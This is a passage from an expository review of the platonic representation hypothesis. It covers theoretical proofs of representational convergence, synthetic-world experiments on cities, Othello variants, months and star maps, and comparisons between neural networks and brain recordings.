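The translations between models came from existing networks, but several researchers have tried to prove that training must produce representations that agree. Each proof starts from assumptions about the data and the training method, and its implications for content depend mostly on those assumptions.

### Pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues accompanied their measurements with a proof about an idealised world of discrete events. A camera or a writer observes each event through a one-to-one function, so an event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. Two events co-occur if they happen within a certain time of each other.

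The learner in the proof is *contrastive*. It receives pairs of observations, some of them genuine (from nearby moments) and others put together at random, and it has to tell which are genuine. It converts each observation into a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries, as its score for the pair. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine, which equals:

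log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a genuine pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities of each observation. The constant is zero if half the training pairs are genuine. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* and *b* each have a probability of 0.1, so a random pair consists of them with probability 0.01. If the probability for a genuine pair is 0.04, their PMI is log(0.04/0.01) = log 4, or about 1.39. A PMI of zero means two observations occur together as often as they would by chance.

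The inner products of a perfectly trained learner therefore reproduce the whole table of PMI values, apart from the constant. Inner products determine every length and angle among the vectors, so two learners with the same table have the same vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

However, not every table of numbers can consist of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that a PMI table can, after adding a constant, if the world is "smooth enough", but their condition is very strict. Suppose there are a thousand equally common events, and half of each event's genuine pairs match it with itself. The condition requires the PMI values for all pairs of different events to lie within about 0.007 of one another, so dogs could hardly be more closely associated with leashes than with submarines. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a learner might approximate other tables well. Li,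 Ying and colleagues (2026) still considered it unclear why inner products approximate PMI effectively, and set out to explain it in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*.

### What the one-to-one assumption does

So far the proof concerns one kind of observation. The one-to-one assumption extends it to others. If a picture *x* appears whenever a certain event *z* happens and at no other time, the picture and the event have the same probability, and so do pairs of pictures and pairs of events. The same is true of a caption *y*. Therefore:

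PMI(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*ᵦ) = PMI(*y*ₐ, *y*ᵦ)

A learner trained only on pictures and a learner trained only on captions end up with the same table.

The equality fails if one caption fits several events. Suppose writers use the same sentence for event *a* and for a third event *c*, which also has a probability of 0.1 but co-occurs with *b* only as often as chance predicts. The sentence has a probability of 0.2 and co-occurs with the sentence for *b* with probability 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so their PMI is log(0.05/0.02), or about 0.92. The picture learner has two values, 1.39 for *a* and 0 for *c*, where the text learner has only one, and more training won't remove this difference.

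The opposite case, where one event has several possible observations, can be less harmful. If event *a* produces one of two photographs at random, each photograph has a probability of 0.05 and pairs with *b* with probability 0.02, so the PMI is still log 4. But this only holds if the choice of photograph is independent of everything else. If the same photographer took the pictures of *a* and *b*, the PMI between the pictures will partly reflect the photographer's style.

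Real pictures and captions violate the assumption in both directions, since one picture can fit many captions and one caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues describe such data as inherently many-to-many. The proof also requires the two learners to observe the same events, equally often and alongside the same other events. People photograph weddings more often than tax returns, and probably don't write about them in the same proportions. A collection of unrelated photographs has no sequence of events, so contrastive vision models commonly treat two crops of one photograph as a genuine pair. Nothing ensures that these crops co-occur in the same pattern as sentences.

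### Models that make the same predictions

The language models in the original experiments were trained to predict the next token, not by contrastive learning, and an older kind of proof applies to them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers models that score each possible output *y* for an input *x* by the inner product *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) and convert the scores into probabilities. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers have this form.

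Suppose two such models assign exactly the same probabilities. For any two outputs *a* and *b*, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives:

(*g*₁(*a*) − *g*₁(*b*)) · *f*₁(*x*) = (*g*₂(*a*) − *g*₂(*b*)) · *f*₂(*x*)

Each pair of outputs gives one equation of this kind. If the vectors have *M* entries, *M* + 1 sufficiently varied outputs give enough equations to solve for one model's vector in terms of the other's. The solution is *f*₁(*x*) = *A* *f*₂(*x*), where the invertible matrix *A* is the same for every input.

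This is weaker than agreement up to a rotation, because *A* may stretch the space. Suppose one model places a dog at (0, 0), a wolf at (1, 0) and a car at (0, 3). If a second model's space is stretched tenfold in the first direction, its wolf is at (10, 0), and the dog's nearest neighbour is the car instead of the wolf. Models with identical predictions can therefore fail the tests of alignment that researchers apply to vision and language models. The theorem also covers only the last layer before the output, and only models that predict the same things from the same inputs, so it can't be used to compare a vision model with a language model. In practice, Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of four sizes of GPT-2 were more closely related by linear maps than earlier layers were.

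Exact equality of predictions matters a great deal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The logarithms in the proof suggest one way this might happen. If a token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in another, the difference hardly affects the average prediction error, but the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks did have more similar representations.

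*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) obtains agreement up to rotation and overall scale, but for a much simpler kind of network. It explains a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. In the theorem, two networks learn to predict the same labels, and one network's inputs are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Most perfect solutions have hidden layers that don't match, since one layer can stretch the space in some direction and the next layer can undo it. But training on small random batches in effect penalizes large gradients (the corrections computed from individual examples). The perfect solutions with the smallest penalty have hidden layers that all match, both within each network and between the two.

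Ziyin and Chuang point out that this cause differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, which were many tasks, greater capacity and simpler solutions. It is also easy to disrupt, since agreement fails if training includes weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), if each network's inputs contain extra features that the other's lack, or if the two networks learn differently transformed labels. A vision model and a language model have no common set of labels, so the theorem is a poor guide to why they agree. The proof also does not depend on what the labels mean. It works for any linear rule with suitable random noise, even one that describes nothing.

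### A theorem for joint-embedding models

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a result about a method that researchers use on real pictures and text. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of inputs that the researcher treats as views of the same thing. Training rewards it for giving the two views similar vectors, while a further term prevents it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

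- The world has finitely many states, and each modality turns different states into different observations.
- The training pairs relate the same states, with the same probabilities, in every modality.
- Each network reaches the exact optimum for unlimited data.
- The optimum is unique apart from rotations.

If *g*(*z*) is a modality's observation of state *z*, and *f* is the network trained on that modality, then *f*(*g*(*z*)) = *Q* *h*(*z*). The function *h* is the same for all modalities, and *Q* is a rotation or reflection that may differ between them. This follows because each modality only relabels the states, so every network is solving the same problem. If that problem has one solution up to rotation or reflection, the networks' representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

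The main difficulty is the assumption of uniqueness. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for vectors that average zero and have uncorrelated entries with a variance of 1, provided that the training pairs single out some directions clearly enough from the rest. To see why the pairs matter, suppose the world has four equally common states (dog, wolf, car and bus) and the network gives each a single number. If half of the dog's pairs are with the wolf and half of the car's are with the bus, the best solution gives 1 to both animals and −1 to both vehicles, or the reverse. If every pair instead contains the same state twice, the network could equally well give 1 to the dog and the car and −1 to the wolf and the bus. Identical inputs get identical numbers whatever the network does, so both solutions are optimal, and no rotation turns one into the other. With three numbers for each state, the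 optimum is unique again, but it places all four states equally far apart.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises this objection. Balestriero and LeCun introduce their pairs as "two observations of one scene". If each scene has only one observation, such a pair is the same observation twice. Their formal statement also allows pairs of different but related states. The theorem does have content for those pairs, but the similarity structure then comes from the pairs themselves. The dog ends up near the wolf because the training data paired them, and the modalities agree because the theorem assumes they all pair the same states.

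Two extensions relax the assumptions. If the modalities pair states differently, the misalignment has an upper limit that depends on how much the pairings differ. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the misalignment never exceeded 18 per cent of that limit. Balestriero and LeCun also allow a state to have many observations, which may differ in wording or camera angle. Two crops of one photograph share their lighting, so a network that learns from such pairs may use some of its dimensions to represent lighting, and no caption network can match those dimensions. Two separate photographs of a scene ideally share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that next-token prediction has a similar weakness, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share the author's style.

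### The same captions in different pairs

To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. The networks received the same captions and no pictures, but differed in what they learned to match or predict. The table shows their nearest-neighbour scores on 1,000 test pairs when compared with two image networks, DINOv2 and a small one that Balestriero and LeCun trained themselves. The chance score is 0.01.

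| What the text network learned from | Small image network | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching different captions of one picture | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| Matching masked parts of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Predicting the next token | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| Predicting the next token in two joined captions | 0.043 | 0.132 |

This is good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, since the captions stayed the same. In the last row, joining two captions of one picture gave the next-token network the same information about which captions belong together, but it helped much less.

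The effect also appeared at a larger scale. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia items. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a next-token network trained on the same texts scored 0.111. But two of the three texts for each web image came from an automatic captioner whose vision component, CLIP, had learned from pictures paired with text. In a smaller test, replacing the automatic captions with a paraphrase written without access to the picture lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with large language models therefore depends partly on these captions.

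None of the experiments fully meets the theorem's assumptions, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, the kind of pair that their theory counts as inferior. In a test with video clips, image networks trained on different frames of a clip agreed better with text networks than those trained on crops of one frame did. But the networks trained on crops agreed better with DINOv2, scoring 0.144 against 0.132. This fits the theory, which predicts agreement between networks trained on similar kinds of pairs. A higher alignment score therefore need not indicate a better model of the world, because two networks may agree more when they share a limitation.

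Different captions of a Flickr photo of a dog on a beach have both the photo and the scene in common. A text network that ignores the captions' wording could still represent either the dog on the beach or the photo of it.

### What counts as an event

An "event" in Huh and colleagues' proof may be just an index of observations, and they suggest in a footnote that the joint distribution of the indices might itself be the platonic reality. The proof allows this because it uses no facts about what events are. Suppose someone numbers 1,000 captioned pictures. The numbers could be the events, with the pictures and captions as one-to-one observations of them. The pictures could also be the events, with each caption as an observation of its picture. Both choices give the same PMI table.

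The one-to-one assumption therefore guarantees that a vision network and a text network will agree, but it also makes lighthouses, pictures of lighthouses and captions about lighthouses interchangeable. If the assumption held exactly, no fact about co-occurrence could favour one of these as what a network's states are about. Where it fails, for example because one caption fits two events, the co-occurrence tables differ, and a network might follow one table more closely than the others. But the proof then no longer guarantees that the two networks will agree.

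It is hard to choose the events for much of the text that language models learn from. A novel, a line of computer code and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" don't report observations. The proof can still cover them if the event is the writing of the sentence, or its number in a list, but then the shared structure would not be that of a world the text describes.

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial languages from grammars that share their more abstract rules but differ in the rules closer to the actual symbols. The sentences don't describe any world, so the languages share only a hidden structure in how their strings are made. From this setup, the researchers derived how an ideal next-token predictor would represent sentences, and the results agreed well with language models trained on the same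 data. The theory explains why representations of different languages are most similar in a model's middle layers.

A proof about content would have to connect representations to whatever produced the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation *statistically identifiable* if training always leads to the same one, up to some simple transformation, and *structurally identifiable* if training always recovers the hidden factors that generated the data. Roeder and colleagues' theorem proves only statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues extend such results to the inner layers of many networks, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances.

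They also prove that if a network compresses its input and then reconstructs it perfectly, each dimension of its representation approximately matches one hidden factor in the data, once a standard method for separating independent signals has been applied. The factors must be statistically independent and must not follow a normal distribution, and changing them must change the data smoothly and nearly preserve distances. One of their examples is a set of images of a white square at different horizontal positions. The result doesn't determine the order of the factors or the direction of each, such as whether position increases to the left or to the right.

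Of these proofs, this one comes closest to establishing determinate content, because it can distinguish a dimension for the square's position from one for its size. But it depends on assumptions about the source of the data that are hard to check for photographs from the internet. Nelson and colleagues say that a similar assumption in earlier work can't be tested without access to the true factors. Even for the square, the factor could be its position in the image or the position of a real white tile in front of a fixed camera. If one is proportional to the other, the theorem applies equally to both.

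## Experiments that vary the world, the task and the data separately

An experimenter who builds a small artificial world knows exactly what produced the training data, and can separately change the world, the questions about it or the names in it. Experimenters can do a more limited version of this with natural text when its subject is simple enough to measure, such as the calendar or the night sky.

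### Seven tasks about the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the positions of 5,075 real cities as the world. Each city had a code instead of a name, and the training data consisted of geometric questions about the cities, with answers. One of the seven tasks was distance, and a line from it gives the distance between cities c_0865 and c_4879 as 769. The other six concerned angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, whether something lies inside a shape and whether two line segments cross. Small transformers learned to predict these lines character by character, without ever receiving the cities' coordinates.

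Networks that each learned a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional surface, the compass task scattered clusters and the "inside" task a diffuse cloud. Yet Park could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's activations fitted to predict a known quantity. The networks therefore contained similar information about the cities' positions in different geometries. Even networks that learned the same task from different starting weights often had different geometries.

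Training each network on more tasks made the representations alike, which a shared world alone had not done. Park trained further networks on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. Their average CKA was higher than for single-task networks and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. This fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Neither better performance nor wider networks explain the rise, since the single-task networks were about as accurate on their own tasks and Park used one architecture throughout.

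This is better evidence for the "world" explanation than any comparison of ready-made models. Two networks with no task in common learned from different questions and answers, and the positions of the cities linked the two datasets. But the case is very favourable because every answer follows exactly from the coordinates, whereas real text contains errors and gaps and reflects what its writers found interesting. Park also tested only one kind of data, so the experiment provides little evidence about agreement between vision and language.

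Park then took a network that had learned all seven tasks, whose main directions of variation already resembled a world map, and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Further training on angle questions about Atlantis improved the network's answers about the new cities on every task, while training on distance questions improved only its answers about distance. Training on distance and a second task together gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. A probe fitted on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the extra training included distance. When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the probe located it as well as any other place.

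A network can therefore have an orderly map and still store new cities outside it. This is a difficulty for the view that a state's content is its position in a structure. After distance training, the network could answer distance questions about an Atlantis city even though the city's state had the wrong position on the map, or none. A theory based on how the network uses the state would give that state a content that a theory based on position would not.

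### One game under two sets of names

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Earlier researchers found that a probe can read the board position from the states of a network trained only on lists of moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) changed the rules and the names of the squares separately. In its NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped row flip. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and the opening position and the rule for legal moves also differ. Iago keeps the rules of the ordinary game ("Classic") but scrambles the tokens, so the token for one square in Classic names another square in Iago.

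Each network was trained on an equal mixture of Classic and one variant, with 20 million games of each. Separate probes were fitted for Classic and the variant, each with 192 directions, one for each of the states "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each of the 64 squares. Cosine similarity was then measured between matching directions in the two probes, before and after the rotation that best aligned one set with the other.

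| Games compared | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

A rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled directions to 0.68, so the 0.98 for Iago should be compared with that baseline. Chawla and colleagues also tested how the network uses its states. They fitted one rotation on paired Classic and Iago games, then applied it to the network's activity at a single layer while the network processed new Classic games. Applying the rotation at any of the first seven of the eight layers made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

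The structure of the representations depended on the rules of the game and little on the names used as tokens. In the network that learned Classic and NoMidFlip, the more often the two sets of rules left a square in different states, the more its representations differed between the games. In the last layer, how often the states differed accounted for 95 per cent of the variation among squares.

The result is limited because a single network learned both games. Sharing weights may have led it to reuse one structure, and two separate networks might not match so well. The representations also depended on how common each game was in the data. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 are still legal in Classic after ten moves, so a longer sequence that fits both games almost certainly came from Classic. For such sequences, a probe recovered the Classic board with 99 per cent accuracy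 and the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent, although both boards were consistent with the moves.

### Worlds with the same structure

Two worlds are *isomorphic* if some one-to-one mapping between their items preserves every relation. Classic and Iago are isomorphic by design, and a rotation makes their representations nearly coincide. Someone who knew only the distances among the network's states could not tell which set of names went with those states. They could tell if they also knew the input tokens, but the tokens connect the states to something outside the structure.

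The second world could be a feud instead of a board game. If 64 villages changed hands between two families by Othello's rules, a record of the feud could be the same list of tokens as a collection of Othello games, and training on either would produce the same network. Similarly, equally spaced musical tones and shades of grey could produce matching distances.

A single game can also be symmetric, like the four items at the corners of a square. Othello starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, with like colours diagonally opposite. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves this position unchanged, so opposite corners have the same role in the game. In Park's distance task, a mirror image of the world map would also produce the same distances.

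Structure still rules out many candidate contents. NoMidFlip is not isomorphic to Classic, and the network's states differed where the two games differed. These experiments suggest that structure can narrow a state's content to a set of isomorphic alternatives, but that something else must determine which one it is.

### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this shape from word statistics. They counted how often each pair among 25,000 common words appeared near each other in English Wikipedia, and built a table whose entries approximate the PMI values from Huh and colleagues' proof. They then kept only the table's strongest patterns and gave each word a vector with one coordinate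 per pattern.

The entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and July do. Each month's row in the table is therefore the previous month's row shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are always waves, and if months that are further apart co-occur less, the strongest wave completes one cycle a year. It comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, so month number *m* gets these two coordinates, apart from their scale:

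(cos(30° × *m*), sin(30° × *m*))

These points lie evenly spaced on a circle. Faster waves contribute smaller coordinates, which bend the circle into a saddle. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for the years 1700 to 2020, since years don't repeat in a cycle. It also predicts slow waves across the map for the American states. Karkada and colleagues found all these shapes in their word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

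### The deletion test

Karkada and colleagues tested the obvious explanation for the circle, that it comes from sentences that mention two months, such as "from March to April". They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level, which they liken to deleting all such sentences. The months still formed a circle in the right order when each word's vector had 1,000 entries.

The information had survived in the months' relations to other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues proved why this happens in a model where the time of year, *t*, is a hidden variable that affects many words at once. Each word *i* has its own season, *t*ᵢ, and becomes more common near it:

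*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

The function *g* is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives:

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)]

*K* depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. Suppose for simplicity that the year has two equal halves, winter and summer. "December", "January" and "ski" are 1.5 times as common as average in winter and half as common in summer, and "beach" is the reverse. "December" then occurs with "ski" (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times as often as chance predicts, and with "beach" only 0.75 times as often. The same is true of "January". If the link between "December" and "January" is erased, their shared relations to "ski" and "beach" still put them close together.

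This is robust because every seasonal word strengthens the yearly wave, so the wave's strength grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries however large the table is, and this table has 625 million. With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to noticeably alter the strongest patterns or the months' places in them. The result requires compression, because vectors with enough entries could reproduce the whole altered table, including the erased part.

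This makes it hard to dismiss the circle as a product of stock phrases. Seasons, like mountains and trails, affect what people write about, and the vectors recover the order of the months even without direct evidence. But the proof requires only a variable that influences many words, so it would also work if *t* were a convention among writers. The text also reflects the seasons where its writers live. An encyclopedia written entirely in Australia would presumably produce the same circle of months, but with the positions of "ski" and "beach" swapped.

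Karkada and colleagues also found that where the text and the calendar differ, the word vectors follow the text. The vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss, even though those years were no longer than any others. Context can correct some of this. When the researchers gave Gemma the phrase "The month of the year is May", its vector for "May" moved back towards the circle.

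### The night sky in star guides

Language models also contain a rough map of the sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", filling in X with the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. A linear formula fitted on the other objects predicted each object's position in the sky from the model's internal representations. It worked in six of the seven models, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The map almost disappeared from the main directions of variation in these representations when the sentences concerned something else, such as an object's age.

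Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that the models arranged the stars as observers see them in the sky, where two stars can be neighbours although one is much further away. They could exclude two rival structures. One was a flat star chart, which has to cut the sky along some line and separate neighbours on either side of it. The other was based on the stars' distances from Earth, which vary about a thousandfold. This is a good example of structure narrowing down content, because the stars' layout in space is not isomorphic to their layout in the sky.

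To find out whether co-occurrence in text could explain the map, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the mathematics used for the months to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, their word vectors consist of spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. The first three harmonics place the objects on a sphere, and the rest add finer ripples. Five of the seven models showed these ripples in the predicted order.

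Storan and colleagues then counted words in four old astronomy books totaling 131,000 words and used only those counts to place 39 objects on the celestial sphere. The mean cosine between estimated and true directions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. The median was 0.68, an error of about 47 degrees. Directions estimated from the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, had a mean cosine of 0.92. In simulations, word counts needed 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind to give a map as good as the model's.

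The choice of books weakens this result. Storan and colleagues selected the four books from a set of 24 because the books' word statistics correlated with true angles in the sky. In 17 million words of general Wikipedia text, the correlation was only 0.01. The study therefore shows that a map of the sky can be recovered from some writing about the sky, mostly guides that lead the reader from one star to the next, but not from text in general. A large model plausibly learned from many such guides, but the study didn't test this.

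Their theory also applies to sequences that don't describe anything. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of chords stays roughly the same when all the chords are transposed or inverted, and the resulting vectors form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related. The chords are arranged according to the circle without describing it, and the method recovers this arrangement in the same way as it recovers the sky.

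### How much word associations explain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much apparent knowledge of geography and history could come from word associations. The study took places and historical figures from published lists and used a linear probe to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. The probe's inputs included GloVe vectors and vectors for Wikipedia articles, which record the words and links that accompany each place or person. *R*² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts.

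| Representation | Latitude, *R*² | Median error for places | Year of death, *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Most of the language model's advantage over GloVe came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Knowing the country alone would give an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions correlated with true latitude at only about 0.36. When Barenholtz fitted the probe without one continent and tested it there, predictions from every representation were less accurate than guessing that continent's average position. A consistent world map should have allowed better predictions. Park's probe, by contrast, could locate Atlantis even though it was fitted without any cities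 in that ocean, provided that the network had learned about Atlantis from the start.

These results support the view that the geometry comes from the statistics of the data, since simple counts reproduce much of it and the geometry is distorted where the counts are distorted. They equally support the view that those statistics reflect structure in the world. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and neighbours, so their names appear in similar contexts. Both views can be true at once, as they are in the hidden-variable proof. Some philosophers would add that tracking the statistics is a way of tracking the world. An experiment can separate the two views only by breaking the link between the world and the text.

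### Data that misdescribe the world

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct ones had no advantage. This held for networks of up to 3 billion parameters, although correct solutions had a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design. When four-fifths of the solutions followed the false rule, the network gave the false solution the higher probability in 90 per cent of pairs.

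Consistent errors are about as easy to learn as the truth. This suggests that networks might also converge on a false structure if their data consistently described it, but Krestnikov measured the probabilities of answers, not the geometry of representations. Another experiment replaced names in half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Again, the networks showed no bias toward the original text.

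However, replacing names is the wrong manipulation for a question about content. If every name has its own replacement, the altered paragraphs are isomorphic to the originals, just as Iago is to Classic. They could be read as false statements about Japan, or as true statements about France in a language where "Japan" means France. Fiction is closer to the right manipulation because it has a structure of its own. Louwerse and Benesh, in a study cited by *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), report that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, so recovering a map from text does not prove that the place exists.

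A better test would keep the city names and change the relations between the cities. In Park's setup, an experimenter could compute the answers from a map on which South America lies in the Pacific. If several networks learned different tasks from this same false map, they would presumably converge on it as closely as Park's networks converged on the true one, since they would have no other source of information. Giving each network mostly true answers with a different set of errors would be more informative. If larger networks agreed more with one another and with the true map, even about cities that were misplaced in their own data, that would be evidence that they were converging on the world. If each network kept its own errors, the networks would agree only where their data agreed.

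Even then, the geometry alone couldn't show that a network with the false map was mistaken. As with a street plan, something else would have to determine whether the map represents the real South America or an imaginary one that the map fits better.

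## Comparisons between models and brain recordings

All the networks in the earlier comparisons learned from data that people had collected or generated for them. A child learns about cups, chairs and dogs by seeing and touching them long before reading about them. If a brain and a network trained on internet data still arrange the same items in similar ways, a shared training set can't be the reason. Huh and colleagues mention this kind of agreement as further support for their hypothesis, and neuroscientists have been measuring it for more than a decade.

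### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

Most of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields around the head, and it responds quickly but locates activity imprecisely. Electrodes placed on the brain are both fast and spatially precise, but only surgical patients have them.

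The more common method of comparison uses regression. Researchers present the same images or sentences to a person and a model, put the model's vectors into a table *X* and the brain responses into a table *Y*, and look for the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the brain from the model. The second penalises large weights to reduce overfitting to noise. Researchers then use *W* to predict responses to new items, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's *brain score*. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1, so some studies report the score as a share of the highest score possible given the noise.

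In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues used regression to compare vision networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. The better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses, even though the networks had not been trained on neural data. This was an early sign that more capable networks might also resemble the brain more closely.

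The other method, RSA, can give a different result from regression. Suppose a brain area responds only to whether a picture contains an animal. A network with a thousand units might carry that information in one direction of its activation space and use the rest for colours and textures. Regression would give the network a nearly perfect score, because it can use that one direction and ignore the others. RSA would give it a low score, because the distances between its representations of different pictures depend mostly on colours and textures.

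A high score of either kind also does not show what the two systems share. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, simulated a brain that registered five properties of an object: two coordinates of position, plus size, orientation and colour. One model kept only position and another kept only the other three. Their RSA scores with the brain were 0.57 and 0.72, and both scored 0.99 on a measure based on the best-matching direction. The two models had no properties in common, but a reader could not tell that from these scores. RSA is also sensitive to irrelevant changes. When Kamitani added a constant offset to the simulated responses in each recording session, RSA fell from 1.00 to 0.29, although the brain still registered the same five properties.

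### Photographs, satellite images and cells

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the vision network DINOv3, independently varying their size, training images and amount of training. They used regression to compare the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG recordings from four other people. Each person in the fMRI dataset had viewed up to 10,000 photographs.

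Training roughly tripled the networks' average correlation with the fMRI recordings, which started at 0.03. Size mattered much less, as a network with 21 million parameters averaged 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion averaged 0.107. These averages are low partly because they include areas well outside the visual system, and the best voxel reached about 0.45. The networks came to resemble early visual areas first and prefrontal areas much later in training. Their first layers matched the earliest MEG responses.

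The study's most useful evidence about content comes from three networks that differed only in their training images. Each was trained on 10 million images of one kind, either ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more as they trained, but the one trained on photographs scored highest, both in early visual cortex and in a prefrontal area. Satellites record the same world as people's cameras do, so how closely a network resembles the brain depends partly on the view of that world it gets. This favours the "data" explanation, although Huh and colleagues expect full convergence only from large networks with ample data, and 10 million images may be too few. The test pictures were also ordinary photographs, so the network trained on photographs may have scored higher simply because it represents them in more detail.

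### What people, vision models and language models share

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, applied RSA to the same eight people. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas and compared every area with 37 vision and language models, giving the language models captions of the photographs. Vision models agreed most with people in the areas where people's similarity structures agreed most with one another. A simple curve relating these two kinds of agreement accounted for 94 per cent of the variation among areas.

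Language models agreed mainly with the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the side of the brain near areas that respond to bodies and movement. They matched this region better than vision models did. In early visual areas, the language models' agreement was near zero or negative.

Much of the agreement among people in the lateral region came from a single distinction, between pictures that contain people or animals and pictures that don't. Removing that distinction lowered the agreement by 30 per cent there, but by only 8 per cent in early visual cortex. The language models' agreement also depended little on how they process sentences, because their first layers already predicted how well the later ones would do. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the match comes from something like a list of the concepts in the caption. In another dataset, where three people briefly saw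 pictures of single objects, the lateral region did not stand out.

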